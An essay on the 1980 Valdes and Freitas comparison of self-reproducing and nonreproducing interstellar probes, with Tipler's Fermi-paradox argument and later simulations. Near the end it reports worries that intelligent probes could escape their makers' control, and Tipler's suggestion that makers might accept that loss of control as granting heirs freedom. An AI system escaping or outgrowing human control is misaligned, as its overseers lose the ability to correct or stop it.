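# Valdes and Freitas on self-reproducing and nonreproducing probes for exploring the Galaxy

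## Interstellar probes and the question the 1980 paper asked

An interstellar probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that travels to another star and reports what it finds. Since 1960, astronomers and engineers have discussed how a civilization might explore the Galaxy with such probes, and have considered two kinds. A nonreproducing probe visits one or more stars without copying itself, so the civilization must build every probe it sends. A self-reproducing probe uses material at its destination to build working copies of itself and sends them to other stars, so the civilization needs to build only the first probe.

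Francisco Valdes, of the astronomy department at the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Freitas had already worked together on a photographic search for objects parked near the Earth and Moon. In their 1980 paper, *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, they asked whether self-reproducing or nonreproducing probes would return reports on more stars within a given time. They found that nonreproducing probes do better in short programmes close to home, and self-reproducing probes in those that last more than about ten thousand years and reach beyond about a thousand light-years.

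Neither kind of probe was new in 1980, and the comparison depends heavily on what earlier authors had assumed about each.

### Bracewell's messenger probes

The idea of the nonreproducing probe began as an objection to radio searches. In 1959 Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had suggested listening for alien transmissions at 1,420 MHz, and Frank Drake was preparing to point a receiver at two nearby stars. These were the first steps in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, doubted that anyone would be transmitting. If the nearest advanced society were 100 light-years away, with a thousand plausible stars within that distance, it would have to run a thousand transmitters for many years to reach us by radio. Each would need far more than a megawatt of power, and for nearly all of Earth's history nobody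 here could have answered.

Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford, thought it would be more sensible for such a society to send a thousand modest probes. Each would enter a circular orbit in the temperate zone of its star, draw power from the starlight and listen for radio transmissions. It would send back any signal it picked up, and the people on the planet would notice echoes arriving seconds or minutes late. If they repeated the echo, this would show that someone had heard the probe, and it could begin its message, perhaps with a television picture of a constellation. Later writers call this craft a Bracewell probe. Centauri Dreams' *Thinking About Bracewell Probes* (2026) notes that it had no means of reproducing.

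The scheme suits only a middling distance between civilizations. Bracewell supposed that a suitable star takes about five billion years to produce one advanced society. If such societies appear and die out at a steady rate, then the fraction *p* of suitable stars that has one at any moment depends on their average lifetime *L*:

*p* = *L* / (5 × 10⁹ years)

With ten million societies among the Galaxy's ten billion suitable stars, *p* is one in a thousand, the nearest neighbour is about 100 light-years away and *L* is five million years, which leaves ample time to send probes to every suitable star in range. With only a thousand societies, the nearest is about 2,000 light-years away and *L* is 500 years, so the senders of even a radio message would typically be extinct before it arrived. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) summarized Bracewell's view as a rule of thumb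 that radio is best if civilizations lie about 10 light-years apart, probes are best at about 100, and contact is practically impossible at about 1,000. The rule is rough, since Bracewell claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy for his star counts and allowed that a few very long-lived societies might exist even in the sparse case.

Freitas pressed the case for probes further than Bracewell had. In another paper of the same year, *Interstellar Probes* (1980), he calculated the most information that radio photons and moving matter could carry for a given amount of energy and time. Photons could carry more, but only by a factor of ten or a hundred. He thought other advantages would then favor probes, because a probe can converse on the spot, without centuries between question and answer, and need not reveal where its makers live. The difference is this small only for engineering at the limits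 of physics. Freitas had in mind societies that can use the entire energy output of a star, so his result doesn't show what resources a civilization like ours would need for probes.

### Project Daedalus

Bracewell wrote in 1960 that humanity would probably send probes to nearby stars within the century, but he did not offer a spacecraft design. Volunteers from the British Interplanetary Society began a four-year design study in 1973 and published it in 1978 as Project Daedalus. Freitas (1979) summarizes the design in *Xenology*. Daedalus is a two-stage rocket weighing 54,000 tonnes, including 50,000 tonnes of fuel. The fuel consists of frozen pellets of deuterium and helium-3, which the engine fuses in rapid pulses. After burning for 3.8 years, the rocket would cruise at about 12% of the speed of light. Some fifty years after launch, it would pass Barnard's Star, six light-years away, without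 slowing down, while up to 18 subprobes collected what data they could. Helium-3 is rare on Earth, so the designers proposed to harvest it from Jupiter's atmosphere with balloon-borne factories. Two five-tonne robots called wardens would make repairs during the flight.

According to *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI* (2019), the Daedalus team reasoned that if people at the start of the space age could conceive a plausible starship, people a century or two later would be much better placed to build one. That argument is fair if the design is plausible. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) still ranks Daedalus as the most detailed concept of its type but judges that some of it would probably not work in practice. The paper also finds the 450-tonne scientific payload extravagant after decades of miniaturization. So the engine may be harder to build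 than the designers hoped, while the payload could be much lighter, and it isn't obvious which correction matters more.

### Machines that copy themselves

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine can copy itself without containing a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. In one of the models that Freitas summarizes, space is a grid of squares, and the machine is a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of 150,000 more. The tail holds coded instructions for building a box *without* a tail. The box follows these instructions to organize the inert squares around it into a second box, then copies the tail and attaches the copy. The tail doesn't need to contain a description of itself because the machine uses it first as instructions and then as something to copy.

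This settles the logical question of self-reproduction but leaves most of the engineering open. Von Neumann's other main model, which assembles physical parts, assumes that plenty of parts are available. A probe arriving at another star finds rock and gas instead, and must carry whatever it needs to turn them into metal, then components, then a spacecraft.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann thought of sending self-reproducing machines to the stars, and they object to the name "von Neumann probe" for that reason. They credit Michael Arbib with introducing the idea to the scientific literature. In 1974 he imagined machines that would build copies of themselves from interstellar gas. Each would reproduce whenever it had travelled a fixed distance, so that a sphere of machines would spread outward from the home planet without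 thinning. Arbib also wondered what would happen if the machines began to mutate. Nigel Calder speculated along similar lines in 1978, as did Chris Boyce in a 1979 book. According to Darling's *von Neumann probe*, Boyce said he took the idea from Arbib's chapter. Boyce's probe would have human-level intelligence, mine asteroids for material, and launch its copies towards neighbouring stars before exploring the system it had reached.

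Freitas and Merkle call the Calder and Boyce versions informal. They credit Freitas with the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-reproducing probe, so Freitas is judging his own work.

### REPRO, step by step

Bracewell influenced that analysis too, and Freitas thanks him for the scepticism, expressed in conversation, that prompted the paper. Its design, REPRO, is a version of the Daedalus probe that stops at its destination.

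Stopping at the target greatly increases the mass a probe needs at launch. Freitas allowed REPRO a payload of about 1,000 tonnes, twice that of Daedalus, to make room for the reproductive equipment. Daedalus needs about 100 tonnes of vehicle at launch for each tonne of payload, so a doubled Daedalus of roughly 100,000 tonnes could stop this payload at the target. But that whole vehicle must first reach cruising speed, which multiplies the launch mass by about another 100. REPRO's fuelled mass is therefore about 10 billion kilograms, roughly 200 times that of Daedalus.

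The builders would assemble and fuel REPRO in orbit around Jupiter. An extra first stage would burn for four years and take it to 12% of the speed of light. REPRO would coast for 43 years to Barnard's Star, drop the empty stage, turn around and slow down by firing its two remaining stages for about four more years. It would then orbit a small moon of a giant planet and land a 443-tonne package, the "seed", along with some repair robots and a 412-megawatt power supply from the last stage.

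For the next 500 years the seed builds more of itself. Since the new machinery also builds machinery, growth is exponential:

*M*(*t*) = *M*₀ exp(*Xt*)

Here *M*₀ is the 443 tonnes that landed and *X* is about 1.3% a year. The mass doubles roughly every half-century, and after 500 years it has grown about 780-fold, into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The machinery then rearranges itself to build probes and completes one new REPRO every 500 years. The scheme is workable only because the seed builds a factory first. Building a new probe directly with the tools that landed would take 390,000 years.

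The factory consists of 13 kinds of robot. Miners dig ore and "chemists" refine it, at 3,860 kilograms a second. About two-thirds of that ore is needed for one scarce metal, molybdenum. Around 21 balloon factories must operate in the giant planet's atmosphere at any time to gather the fuel. Freitas expects each to last 19 years, so the factory has to build 560 of them to fill one probe's tanks. Six memory stores hold the description of the whole system. Three stay near the factory, and crawling vehicles bury the other three on the far side of the moon in case of disaster. As in von Neumann's model, each store holds instructions for copying its contents onto a blank one, but no description of those contents.

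Freitas's design combines figures from Daedalus, a British study, with guesswork. The cruising speed, the ratio of launch mass to payload, the balloon factories, the wardens and the rate at which equipment uses up spare parts all come from Daedalus. Freitas calculated the masses of the extra stage by scaling up the Daedalus components, but did not analyse in detail whether parts of that size would work. The Daedalus reports specify no material for about 55% of the mass other than fuel. For this portion, he assumed the average mix of materials that the United States consumed between 1972 and 1976, leaving out such things as the carbon black in car tyres. He also assumed that a moon about 100 kilometres across, with the composition of an average asteroid, would be available at the target.

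Two other assumptions matter more for the comparison with nonreproducing probes. The first is the 500 years. Freitas set this figure as a requirement, along with the mass of the seed, and solved for the factory that would meet it, rather than deriving it from what the machines could do. The second is that the refineries process ore ten times faster, for their weight, than an aluminium plant in a NASA-published study of space settlements. At the plant's rate, the refining robots would weigh about 590,000 tonnes, well over the mass of the entire factory. So the generation time of about a thousand years is a target that looks attainable if mining technology improves tenfold, and it could be wrong in either direction. Freitas thought that a probe made of more common elements might cut the mass or the reproduction time by a factor of ten or more. Alternatively, a seed that grew for 1,000 years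 before turning to probes could in theory produce three of them every two years.

Freitas called REPRO a simple demonstration of plausibility and "not a set of blueprints", and wrote that its feasibility was unknown because nobody had done a design study for a starship of that size. His cost estimates are even rougher, at about a trillion dollars for Daedalus and a hundred trillion for REPRO. On those figures, a self-reproducing probe is worth its price only if it and its descendants report on at least a hundred times as many systems as one Daedalus would.

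### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

If machines like these are possible, why are none here? Enrico Fermi asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, and the conflict between reasons to expect other civilizations and the lack of any sign of them is now called the Fermi paradox. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traces that phrase to 1977 and argues that Fermi was doubting interstellar travel, while the inference that nobody else exists came from Michael Hart and Frank Tipler. Gray is right about the inference, but what Fermi thought is less clear. Jones's 1985 Los Alamos report, *Where Is Everybody?*, includes a letter from Herbert York, who was at the lunch. York remembered Fermi calculating that visitors should have come "long ago and many times over", which Gray leaves out of his excerpt. York also advised Jones to discount his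 hazier memory of the remarks about interstellar flight, which Gray relies on.

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began from the observation that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He rejected the explanations that travel is infeasible, that the aliens chose not to come, that they have not had time, and that they came and left. He argued that a lack of interest would have to hold for every civilization at every period of its history. He also argued that if each colony sent out its own ships at a tenth of the speed of light, settlers would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that with pauses, which is far less than the Galaxy's age of about ten billion years. Hart concluded that we are probably alone in the Galaxy. His settlers were living beings, and his paper mentions robots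 in only one sentence. Tipler later replaced the settlers with self-reproducing probes.

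## Which kind of probe explores more stars: the 1980 calculation and later simulations

Whether self-reproducing probes count as fast depends on how else a civilization could explore the Galaxy. Valdes and Freitas compared them with a strong alternative, in which a civilization keeps building nonreproducing probes for as long as the programme lasts, for tens of thousands of years if necessary.

### The two programmes

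Valdes and Freitas assumed that target stars are spread evenly through infinite space. They treated about one star in ten as worth a visit, which in the Galaxy's disc gives 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ targets per cubic light-year, or one about every 13 light-years. Both kinds of probe cruise at a tenth of the speed of light and spend a year at each star. A star counts as explored only when the full report has reached home, so the exploration time includes the radio signal's travel time.

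In the nonreproducing programme, the civilization finishes a probe every ten years and gives it sole charge of a block of *n* stars, starting with the nearest block. If *D* is the average distance between targets, the *j*th probe's block lies at a distance of

*r* = *D* [*n*(*j* − 1) + 1]^(1/3)

The cube root is there because the number of stars within a given distance grows as the cube of that distance. The probe's first report reaches home after

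*jτ* + *r*(1/*V* + 1/*c*) + *a*

years, where *τ* is the ten years of building time, *V* the probe's speed, *c* the speed of light and *a* the year of exploration. Another report follows roughly every 133 years until the probe has visited all *n* stars. A Bracewell probe is the case *n* = 1.

In the other programme, the civilization spends 100 years building a single self-reproducing probe and sends it to the nearest target. There it builds *m* daughters, one every 500(1 + 1/*m*) years. The 500 years come from REPRO, and the 1/*m* spreads the time needed to build the factory over all the daughters. Each probe explores only one star. After *G* generations, the probes have reached

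*N** = 1 + *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^*G* = (*m*^(*G*+1) − 1)/(*m* − 1)

stars. The longest flights come first. The original probe's daughters divide the whole region into *m* shares and fly out to them, their own daughters subdivide each share, and the last generation flies only to near neighbours. Each probe reports to its parent, which relays the message towards home.

Valdes and Freitas presented their results as graphs, without a worked case. The following figures come from putting numbers into their formulas and do not appear in their paper. If each probe builds ten daughters and there are six generations after the first probe, the probes reach 1,111,111 stars. The slowest line of descent runs through the tenth daughter in each generation, which means a wait of 5,500 years each time, or 33,000 years in all. Flights and radio signals add about 28,000 years, more than half of it from the first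 long hop of nearly 1,400 light-years. The last report reaches home after about 61,000 years, though the average one arrives some 20,000 years sooner.

In those 61,000 years, the civilization could build 6,100 Bracewell probes and hear from about 5,800 of them. Probes that keep travelling, each assigned a block of about 400 stars, would return roughly 850,000 reports in the same time. That is close to 1.1 million, which is why the self-reproducing probes overtake even the best alternative at around a million stars.

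Over longer periods the gap widens because the three counts grow at different rates. The number of Bracewell reports grows in proportion to time *T* because one more probe leaves every ten years. If the probes never stop travelling, both the number of probes and the number of stars each has visited grow with *T*, so the total grows as *T*². Self-reproducing probes multiply exponentially only at first. They cannot spread faster than they fly, so the stars they have explored lie within a sphere whose radius grows with *T* and whose volume grows as *T*³. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) still describes the search as exponential, limited only by resources. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) correctly says that growth is cubic or quadratic once space runs short.

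### Thresholds, costs and where a probe might come from

Valdes and Freitas found that Bracewell probes return reports faster than any alternative up to about 1,000 stars, which lie within about 100 light-years. Beyond that, nonreproducing probes can compete only if each visits more stars. Past a million stars and about 1,000 light-years, self-reproducing probes outperform them however many stars each one visits. The online text is an earlier draft of the paper, but the published abstract gives the same thresholds. The abstract also gives a duration of more than 10,000 years for the million-star case, but the formulas put that crossover at several tens of thousands of years, so the figure fits the crossover with Bracewell probes better.

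These thresholds moved little when Valdes and Freitas changed the inputs. They tried cruising speeds of 1%, 10% and 50% of the speed of light and found that higher speeds slightly favour self-reproducing probes, as do denser star fields, because both shorten the trips. Cutting the reproduction time from 500 years to 50 raised the number of stars explored by a factor of only ten to a hundred, and launching several self-reproducing probes at the start multiplied it by at most the number launched. They also varied the time to build a nonreproducing probe from one year to a hundred, and still put the crossover with Bracewell probes at about 100 light-years. That distance understates the change in the number of stars, because a sphere only about twice as wide holds ten times as many. By the paper's formulas, a civilization that built a Bracewell probe every year would stay ahead until roughly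 20,000 stars, rather than 1,000.

The two programmes also have very different budgets. At Freitas's prices, the 6,100 nonreproducing probes in the example would cost about sixty times as much as the one self-reproducing probe. Valdes and Freitas therefore made a second comparison, of construction cost per star explored. If a nonreproducing probe costs *q* and a self-reproducing probe costs *Q*, the second is the better buy when

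*N* > *Qn*/*q*

They put *Q*/*q* between Freitas's figure of 100 and an upper limit of 1,000. Self-reproducing probes therefore become cheaper than Bracewell probes after 100 to 1,000 stars, but cheaper than probes that visit 400 stars each only after 40,000 to 400,000. They gain an advantage in cost sooner than in reports returned, provided the copies work and the civilization is willing to wait for them.

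Valdes and Freitas inferred from these results, for SETI, that the makers of a nonreproducing alien probe found in the Solar System most likely live within about 1,000 light-years. A self-reproducing probe probably came from much further away. They added, as a rule of thumb, that nonreproducing probes would come from impulsive, low-technology civilizations in the Galaxy's sparse halo, and self-reproducing ones from patient, advanced civilizations near its dense core.

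Inferring the senders' distance from the type of probe is reasonable if they chose the type that would return the most reports. But a civilization might avoid self-reproducing probes because it thinks they are dangerous, and send nonreproducing ones a long way. The inference that a self-reproducing probe came from far away also assumes that there are many more possible senders far away than nearby, since a nearby civilization's self-reproducing probes would reach us too, and sooner.

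### What the calculation leaves out

Probes never fail in the 1980 calculation. Cartin's *Exploration of the local solar neighborhood I* (2013) simulated fleets of fixed size flying past the nearest stars at up to 1% of the speed of light, where each probe could break down fatally on the way. When a probe had a 90% chance of surviving each parsec (3.3 light-years), 16 probes assigned to 60 star systems reached about 9 of them on average. Doubling the fleet to 32 raised this to about 16, and Cartin found that sending more added little.

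Failures like these would most affect probes that keep travelling from star to star, the closest rivals to self-reproducing probes. With a 90% chance of surviving each parsec, a probe hopping between the 1980 targets would reach about two stars before it broke down, instead of 400. At 99.5%, it would reach only about 50. When a Bracewell probe fails, only one report is lost. The self-reproducing programme could in principle replace lost probes, but Valdes and Freitas assigned each share of the stars to a single daughter probe. If one of the original probe's ten daughters were lost, a tenth of the region would go unexplored.

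Valdes and Freitas also made a generous assumption about the travelling probes' fuel. In Freitas's design, REPRO needs about a hundred times the launch mass to stop just once. Yet they assumed that a nonreproducing probe could stop for a year at each of several hundred stars and require the same ten years of building work as a Bracewell probe.

Copying errors weaken the case for self-reproducing probes. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, describes what he calls a toy model of these errors. Each new probe works 95% as well as its parent and takes longer to reproduce, and a probe that works less than 10% as well as the original cannot reproduce at all. With hops of five light-years, the line dies out after 45 generations, about 225 light-years from home. That distance depends as much on the short hops as on the errors. The 1980 programme reaches a million stars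 in six generations, and with the same 5% loss per generation, the sixth would still work about 74% as well as the original. Longer hops require fewer generations of copying but expose probes to more danger in flight, so a designer would have to balance the two risks.

The thinness of the Galaxy's disc also matters. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, takes the disc to be 1,000 light-years thick and points out that the explored volume grows as *T*³ only until the probes have crossed that thickness. After that they can spread only sideways, and growth falls to *T*², the same rate as for nonreproducing probes that never stop travelling. On the 1980 inputs, the lead of self-reproducing probes would then level off at perhaps a few tens to one. The million-star crossover is less affected, because a sphere with a million targets extends only a few hundred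 light-years beyond the disc on either side.

### Later simulations

Later researchers had the computing power to simulate probes travelling from star to star in a more realistic model of the Galaxy. But none of the four main studies repeats the 1980 comparison, because none simulates both kinds of probe under the same conditions.

In *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* (2007), Bjørk simulated only nonreproducing probes. A large host probe flies to a distant star and releases four or eight subprobes. Each subprobe travels at a tenth of the speed of light, flying past the nearest unvisited star, then the next, until the subprobes have together visited 40,000 stars. They then return to the host, which carries them to another region. Bjørk chose flybys because stopping and starting again would at least halve the number of stars visited in a given time.

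With eight hosts carrying eight subprobes each, it took 292 million years to explore 10,000 such regions, or about 4% of the Galaxy's habitable zone. With 200 hosts it took 15.2 million. Bjørk concluded that searching the Galaxy is painfully slow and that other civilizations may not have had time to find us. But the slowness reflects the size of the fleet more than the probes' inability to reproduce, since 25 times as many probes finished about 19 times sooner. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) shows the same dependence on fleet size with a simple estimate. At a tenth of the speed of light, one ship needs about 10¹¹ years to visit a tenth of the Galaxy's stars, while a very large fleet could explore the Galaxy in as little as a million years. Bjørk's civilization launches its fleet once and never adds to it, whereas the one in the 1980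 paper is still building probes after 60,000 years.

Bjørk's probes never break down either, although the hosts would have to repair themselves for up to a billion years. Bjørk accepts that such a machine would be as hard to build as one that copies itself, and that perfect self-reproducing probes would be much faster, but has reservations about their safety. Their controlling program might need to be intelligent enough to escape its makers' control, and might come to treat its makers as competitors.

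In *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*, Cotta and Morales (2009) kept Bjørk's two-level design and speed, shortened the routes by about 10% and tried much larger fleets. Four hosts with four subprobes each would need about 12 billion years to explore a quarter of the habitable zone. The time falls to 68 million years for 64 hosts with 64 subprobes each, and to 10 to 13 million for 256 hosts with 256 subprobes each, which could explore the whole zone in 40 to 60 million. Cotta and Morales noted that this is within the range of times Tipler had given for self-reproducing probes. They argued that if two methods take about as long, a civilization should prefer the less risky one, which could well be a large nonreproducing fleet.

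This is the best case for nonreproducing probes on a galactic scale, but it depends on a comparison that favours them. Cotta and Morales used the upper end of Tipler's range, 300 million years, which applies to slow self-reproducing probes. Self-reproducing probes as fast as the nonreproducing fleet could finish in a few million years. The fleet also has more than 65,000 subprobes, all of which must work for tens of millions of years. Cotta and Morales count the danger of self-reproduction but assume that nonreproducing probes never fail. A cautious civilization might still accept a search ten times as long to avoid that danger, but the simulation doesn't show that nonreproducing probes could match the speed of self-reproducing ones.

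Neither study simulated self-reproducing probes. Wiley, in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), complained that recent models of exploration had left them out on the strength of old objections, and called this premature. Barlow then put them back with a formula instead of a simulation. If probes fly at speed *v* in hops of length *h*, and each new factory needs a time *R* before it sends out probes of its own, the frontier advances at

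*h* / (*R* + *h*/*v*)

Barlow assumes hops of 100 light-years, a reproduction time of 1,000 years and a speed of 1% of the speed of light. Each hop takes 10,000 years of flight and 1,000 years of building new probes, so the frontier moves at ten-elevenths of the probes' speed, and the probes explore the Galaxy in about ten million years. At a tenth of the speed of light, building would take as long as flying, and the frontier would move at half the probes' speed.

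Barlow compares these ten million years with Bjørk's figure, on the order of 10⁸ years, for nonreproducing probes that fly ten times faster. The two scenarios differ in ways that favor each kind of probe. Bjørk's probes had covered only 4% of the Galaxy in that time, but Bjørk used only eight hosts, while each of Barlow's early factories sends out between 1,000 and 10,000 probes. Barlow also assumes that at least 90% of probes survive each hop and that about a thousand generations can copy themselves reliably.

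Barlow's more useful contribution may be a mixed scheme. To limit the risk of copying errors, each factory would build about ten self-reproducing probes and send cheaper probes that cannot reproduce to all other nearby stars. He estimated that this would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about a thousand. Valdes and Freitas had suggested a different mixture, a probe that reproduces only after a certain number of flybys.

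Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, come closest to a direct test, because they simulated both kinds of probe travelling through the same 200,000 stars at the same initial speed, roughly that of Voyager (0.003% of the speed of light). Each self-reproducing probe collected gas between the stars, used it to build one copy during the flight and released the copy on arrival, so copying took no extra time. The copies were perfect, and every probe had instant access to where all the others had been and were going. Even so, the last 1% of stars took disproportionately long, because a distant probe could claim a star that a nearer one would have reached sooner.

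Self-reproducing probes flying under their own power cut the exploration time from about 10¹⁰ years to between five and ten million. When the probes gained speed by swinging past stars, the time fell from about 10⁸ years to 10⁶. Both reductions are relative to a single nonreproducing probe from *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching, 2012), so they show only that many probes are faster than one. A civilization that launched a nonreproducing Bracewell probe every ten years, as in the 1980 paper, would have sent one to each of the region's 200,000 stars within two million years. The region is only about 190 light-years across, so even at Voyager's speed nearly all of them would arrive within about ten million years, and the powered self-reproducing probes would have little or no lead.

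## The argument that probes should already be here, and the replies

With enough probes, even slow ones can cross the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist then at Berkeley, argued that since none are here, nobody else exists to have sent them. His paper *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* came out in the same year as the comparison by Valdes and Freitas but did not rely on it. According to the Catalan translation, Tipler (1981), *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the journal received the paper on 15 November 1979, about a year before the comparison appeared. Tipler (1982), *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, replied to his critics and has twenty numbered references, none of them to the comparison.

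Valdes and Freitas's result supports one step in Tipler's argument, because it gives a patient civilization that wants to explore millions of stars a reason to choose self-reproducing probes. But Valdes and Freitas drew no conclusion about whether other civilizations exist.

### Tipler's argument

The argument has six premises:

1. A species that can communicate by radio between the stars has rockets at least as good as ours, and within about a century will have a self-reproducing machine with roughly human intelligence.
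2. One such machine can start a chain of copies that reaches every star in the Galaxy. This takes 300 million years with existing rockets, or 4 million years at 5% of the speed of light.
3. The first probes would cost about $3 billion, a tenth of the price of the Apollo programme.
4. A species that wants to communicate with others would launch at least one.
5. About a hundred billion stars are old enough for such a species to have evolved there and for its probes to have reached us.
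6. No such probes are in the Solar System.

If all six are true, no other communicating species has evolved in the Galaxy early enough for its probes to have arrived.

The 300 million years is the width of the Galaxy divided by the speed of the probe. A chemical rocket that swung past Jupiter, fell towards the Sun and fired its engine at the closest point could leave the Solar System at about 90 kilometres a second, 0.03% of the speed of light. For the faster probes, Tipler assumed hops of five light-years, each taking 100 years of flight and 100 years of copying. The frontier then advances one light-year every 40 years and crosses 100,000 light-years in four million. Freitas's REPRO would need about a thousand years to copy itself, which raises the total to 22 million. That is still a small part of the Galaxy's history, so the argument doesn't depend on fast copying.

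The price is more doubtful. It covers three slow probes at under $1 billion each, two of them as backups. The first to arrive would build faster probes from local material. The home civilization would therefore never have to buy fuel for high speeds, but it would wait about ten thousand years for any news. Tipler expected development to cost little because the machines would be useful for other things. By 1982, he allowed for a payload of 1,000 tonnes and estimated that each probe would cost $3 billion to $30 billion.

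Tipler also turned the absence of probes into a number. Let *p* be the chance that a star system produces a communicating species within about five billion years of life arising there. If none of *N* ≈ 10¹¹ old systems has done so, *p* is probably no more than about 1/*N*, or 10⁻¹¹. Drake's equation for the number of civilizations breaks *p* into factors:

*p* = *f*ₚ *n*ₑ *f*ₗ *f*ᵢ *f*꜀

Here *f*ₚ is the fraction of stars with planets and *n*ₑ is the number of habitable planets around each. The other three factors are the probabilities that life arises on a habitable planet, becomes intelligent and attempts interstellar communication. With *f*ₚ at least 0.1 and *n*ₑ equal to 1, the product of these three probabilities is at most 10⁻¹⁰.

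John Willburn called this circular because it assumes that the other systems produced nobody. Tipler replied that we have in effect sampled them all, since any such species would have contacted us. His reasoning is statistically sound if every communicating species sends probes. If only some do, the limit applies to the combined chance that a planet produces a species and that the species launches probes, so we can't use it to distinguish an empty Galaxy from one full of civilizations that send none.

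Tipler argued separately that civilizations that die out or lose interest before they can build the machine would each communicate for no more than about a century. Even on Sagan's optimistic estimate that one appears every ten years, only about ten would exist at a time, too far apart to hold a conversation. But this argument doesn't cover a species that lasts for millions of years and never sends a probe.

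He also cited evolutionary biologists who thought intelligence was very unlikely to evolve twice. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) went further and adopted Francisco Ayala's estimate that the chance of intelligence evolving on an Earth-like planet with single-celled life is below one in 10 to the power of a million, a figure that would make the argument from probes unnecessary.

### Would anyone launch one?

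Tipler argued that almost any reason for sending radio signals is a better reason for sending a probe. The sender doesn't have to guess which frequency the other species uses. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes him as saying that the probe could always put a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across into orbit around their planet. A probe can also find species that never invented radio, and it returns scientific data even if nobody is there. Tipler added that all living things spread into new environments when they can, and that a species that colonizes other stars can outlive its own star.

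*Physics Today* printed a short version of the argument in April 1981 and published readers' responses in March 1982. Preuss and Bolin, in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, welcomed a challenge to Carl Sagan's confidence that civilizations are numerous. Most of the other letters were critical. Frank Drake objected to "the readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". He doubted that anyone would spend more than the cost of Apollo on a result 100,000 years away. To get results within a century, the probe would have to travel at a tenth of the speed of light, which he thought would take at least 10²² joules, or about a hundred years of American energy production.

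Tipler replied in the same issue that the first probe can be slow, and that a fast one would carry thermonuclear fuel instead of drawing on a country's power stations. He estimated that the fast probe would cost $100 trillion, but expected the price to fall a thousandfold in 400 years if raw materials kept getting cheaper relative to wages. That is a long time to extrapolate a price trend. The slow probe is the better answer, although in this reply he gave its speed as only 30 kilometres a second, so it would take about a billion years to cross the Galaxy. That weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because the Galaxy is around ten times older than that.

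Even if probes are cheap, a civilization must be willing to wait for the results. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, pointed out that humans have no research programmes that take a thousand years to produce results, let alone ten thousand. Michael Gerver noted how hard it is to raise $30 billion for projects that will produce results in 10 or 20 years. He could easily believe that the chance of a species spending that much on a result 10,000 years away is below 10⁻¹⁰. If so, every habitable planet in the Galaxy could have produced an intelligent species without any of them sending a probe. Gerver's number is an extremely low guess, but his objection addresses the argument's weakest premise, that some civilization would choose to send probes, which Tipler's calculation of crossing times does not support.

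Jonathan Katz objected that nobody had shown how to build a machine that turns rocks into rockets, and that a forecast of "within a century" could not be proved wrong in the forecaster's lifetime. In 2007, Tipler still expected the machines to be about a century away. Two other correspondents, Eric Jones and Barham Smith, found the idea of colonization by machines silly but thought Tipler's conclusion could hold without them, because their simulations suggested that human migrants could fill the Galaxy within 100 million years.

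### Machines too dangerous to build

Sagan and William Newman gave the best-known reply in their 1983 paper, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. The title refers to their complaint that Tipler had put humanity back in a special position, violating the Copernican principle that we should expect to be ordinary. Tipler relied on the same principle when he assumed that other species would develop technology as we have. He could do so consistently because he was trying to show that assuming many ordinary civilizations leads to a false prediction.

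Sagan and Newman's main objection, according to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), was that self-reproducing probes would spread like a virus, consume much of the Galaxy's raw material and endanger their makers along with everyone else. They argued that any civilization able to build such probes would foresee this and refuse, so the absence of probes would be evidence of prudence.

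*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* credits Sagan and Newman with figures for runaway replication, in which about 150 generations over roughly a million years produce some 10⁴⁷ probes, which then cannibalize one another. Doubling for 150 generations gives about 10⁴⁵, so reaching 10⁴⁷ requires slightly more than two copies per probe. Either total is physically impossible for machines of any useful size. Even if the Galaxy contained a hundred billion stars like the Sun, and the probes converted all of them, 10⁴⁷ probes would weigh only two milligrams each. The figures show how quickly unchecked copying exhausts any supply of matter, but they aren't a realistic estimate of how many probes would exist.

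They also describe a different programme from Tipler's. His machines stop copying once they have made the required number, then explore the system they are in. Thirty-seven doublings would provide one probe for each of a hundred billion stars. To reach 150 doublings, the machines would have to keep copying, against their instructions, for more than a hundred further generations. How serious the danger is therefore depends on whether a civilization can preserve the instruction to stop through repeated copying.

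Tipler had considered in 1979 that probes might escape their makers' control, and he gave three answers. The makers could build the control program so deeply into the machine that any copy without it would not work, much as geneticists cripple the bacteria they use for recombinant DNA. They could have the probes establish colonies of the makers' species, which would destroy any machine that escaped control. Or they might not mind losing control, because the machines would be intelligent beings, and a species that had outgrown racism might regard them as its heirs, with the same right to freedom.

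The built-in control is the most useful of these because it reduces the risk before a probe leaves home. Relying on colonies would require them to remain loyal and competent for millions of years. A species that is content to lose control of its machines would not reassure its neighbours. Tipler later added that radio carries a similar risk, since nobody can predict what the recipients will do with a message, but the comparison is weak because a radio message does not copy itself.

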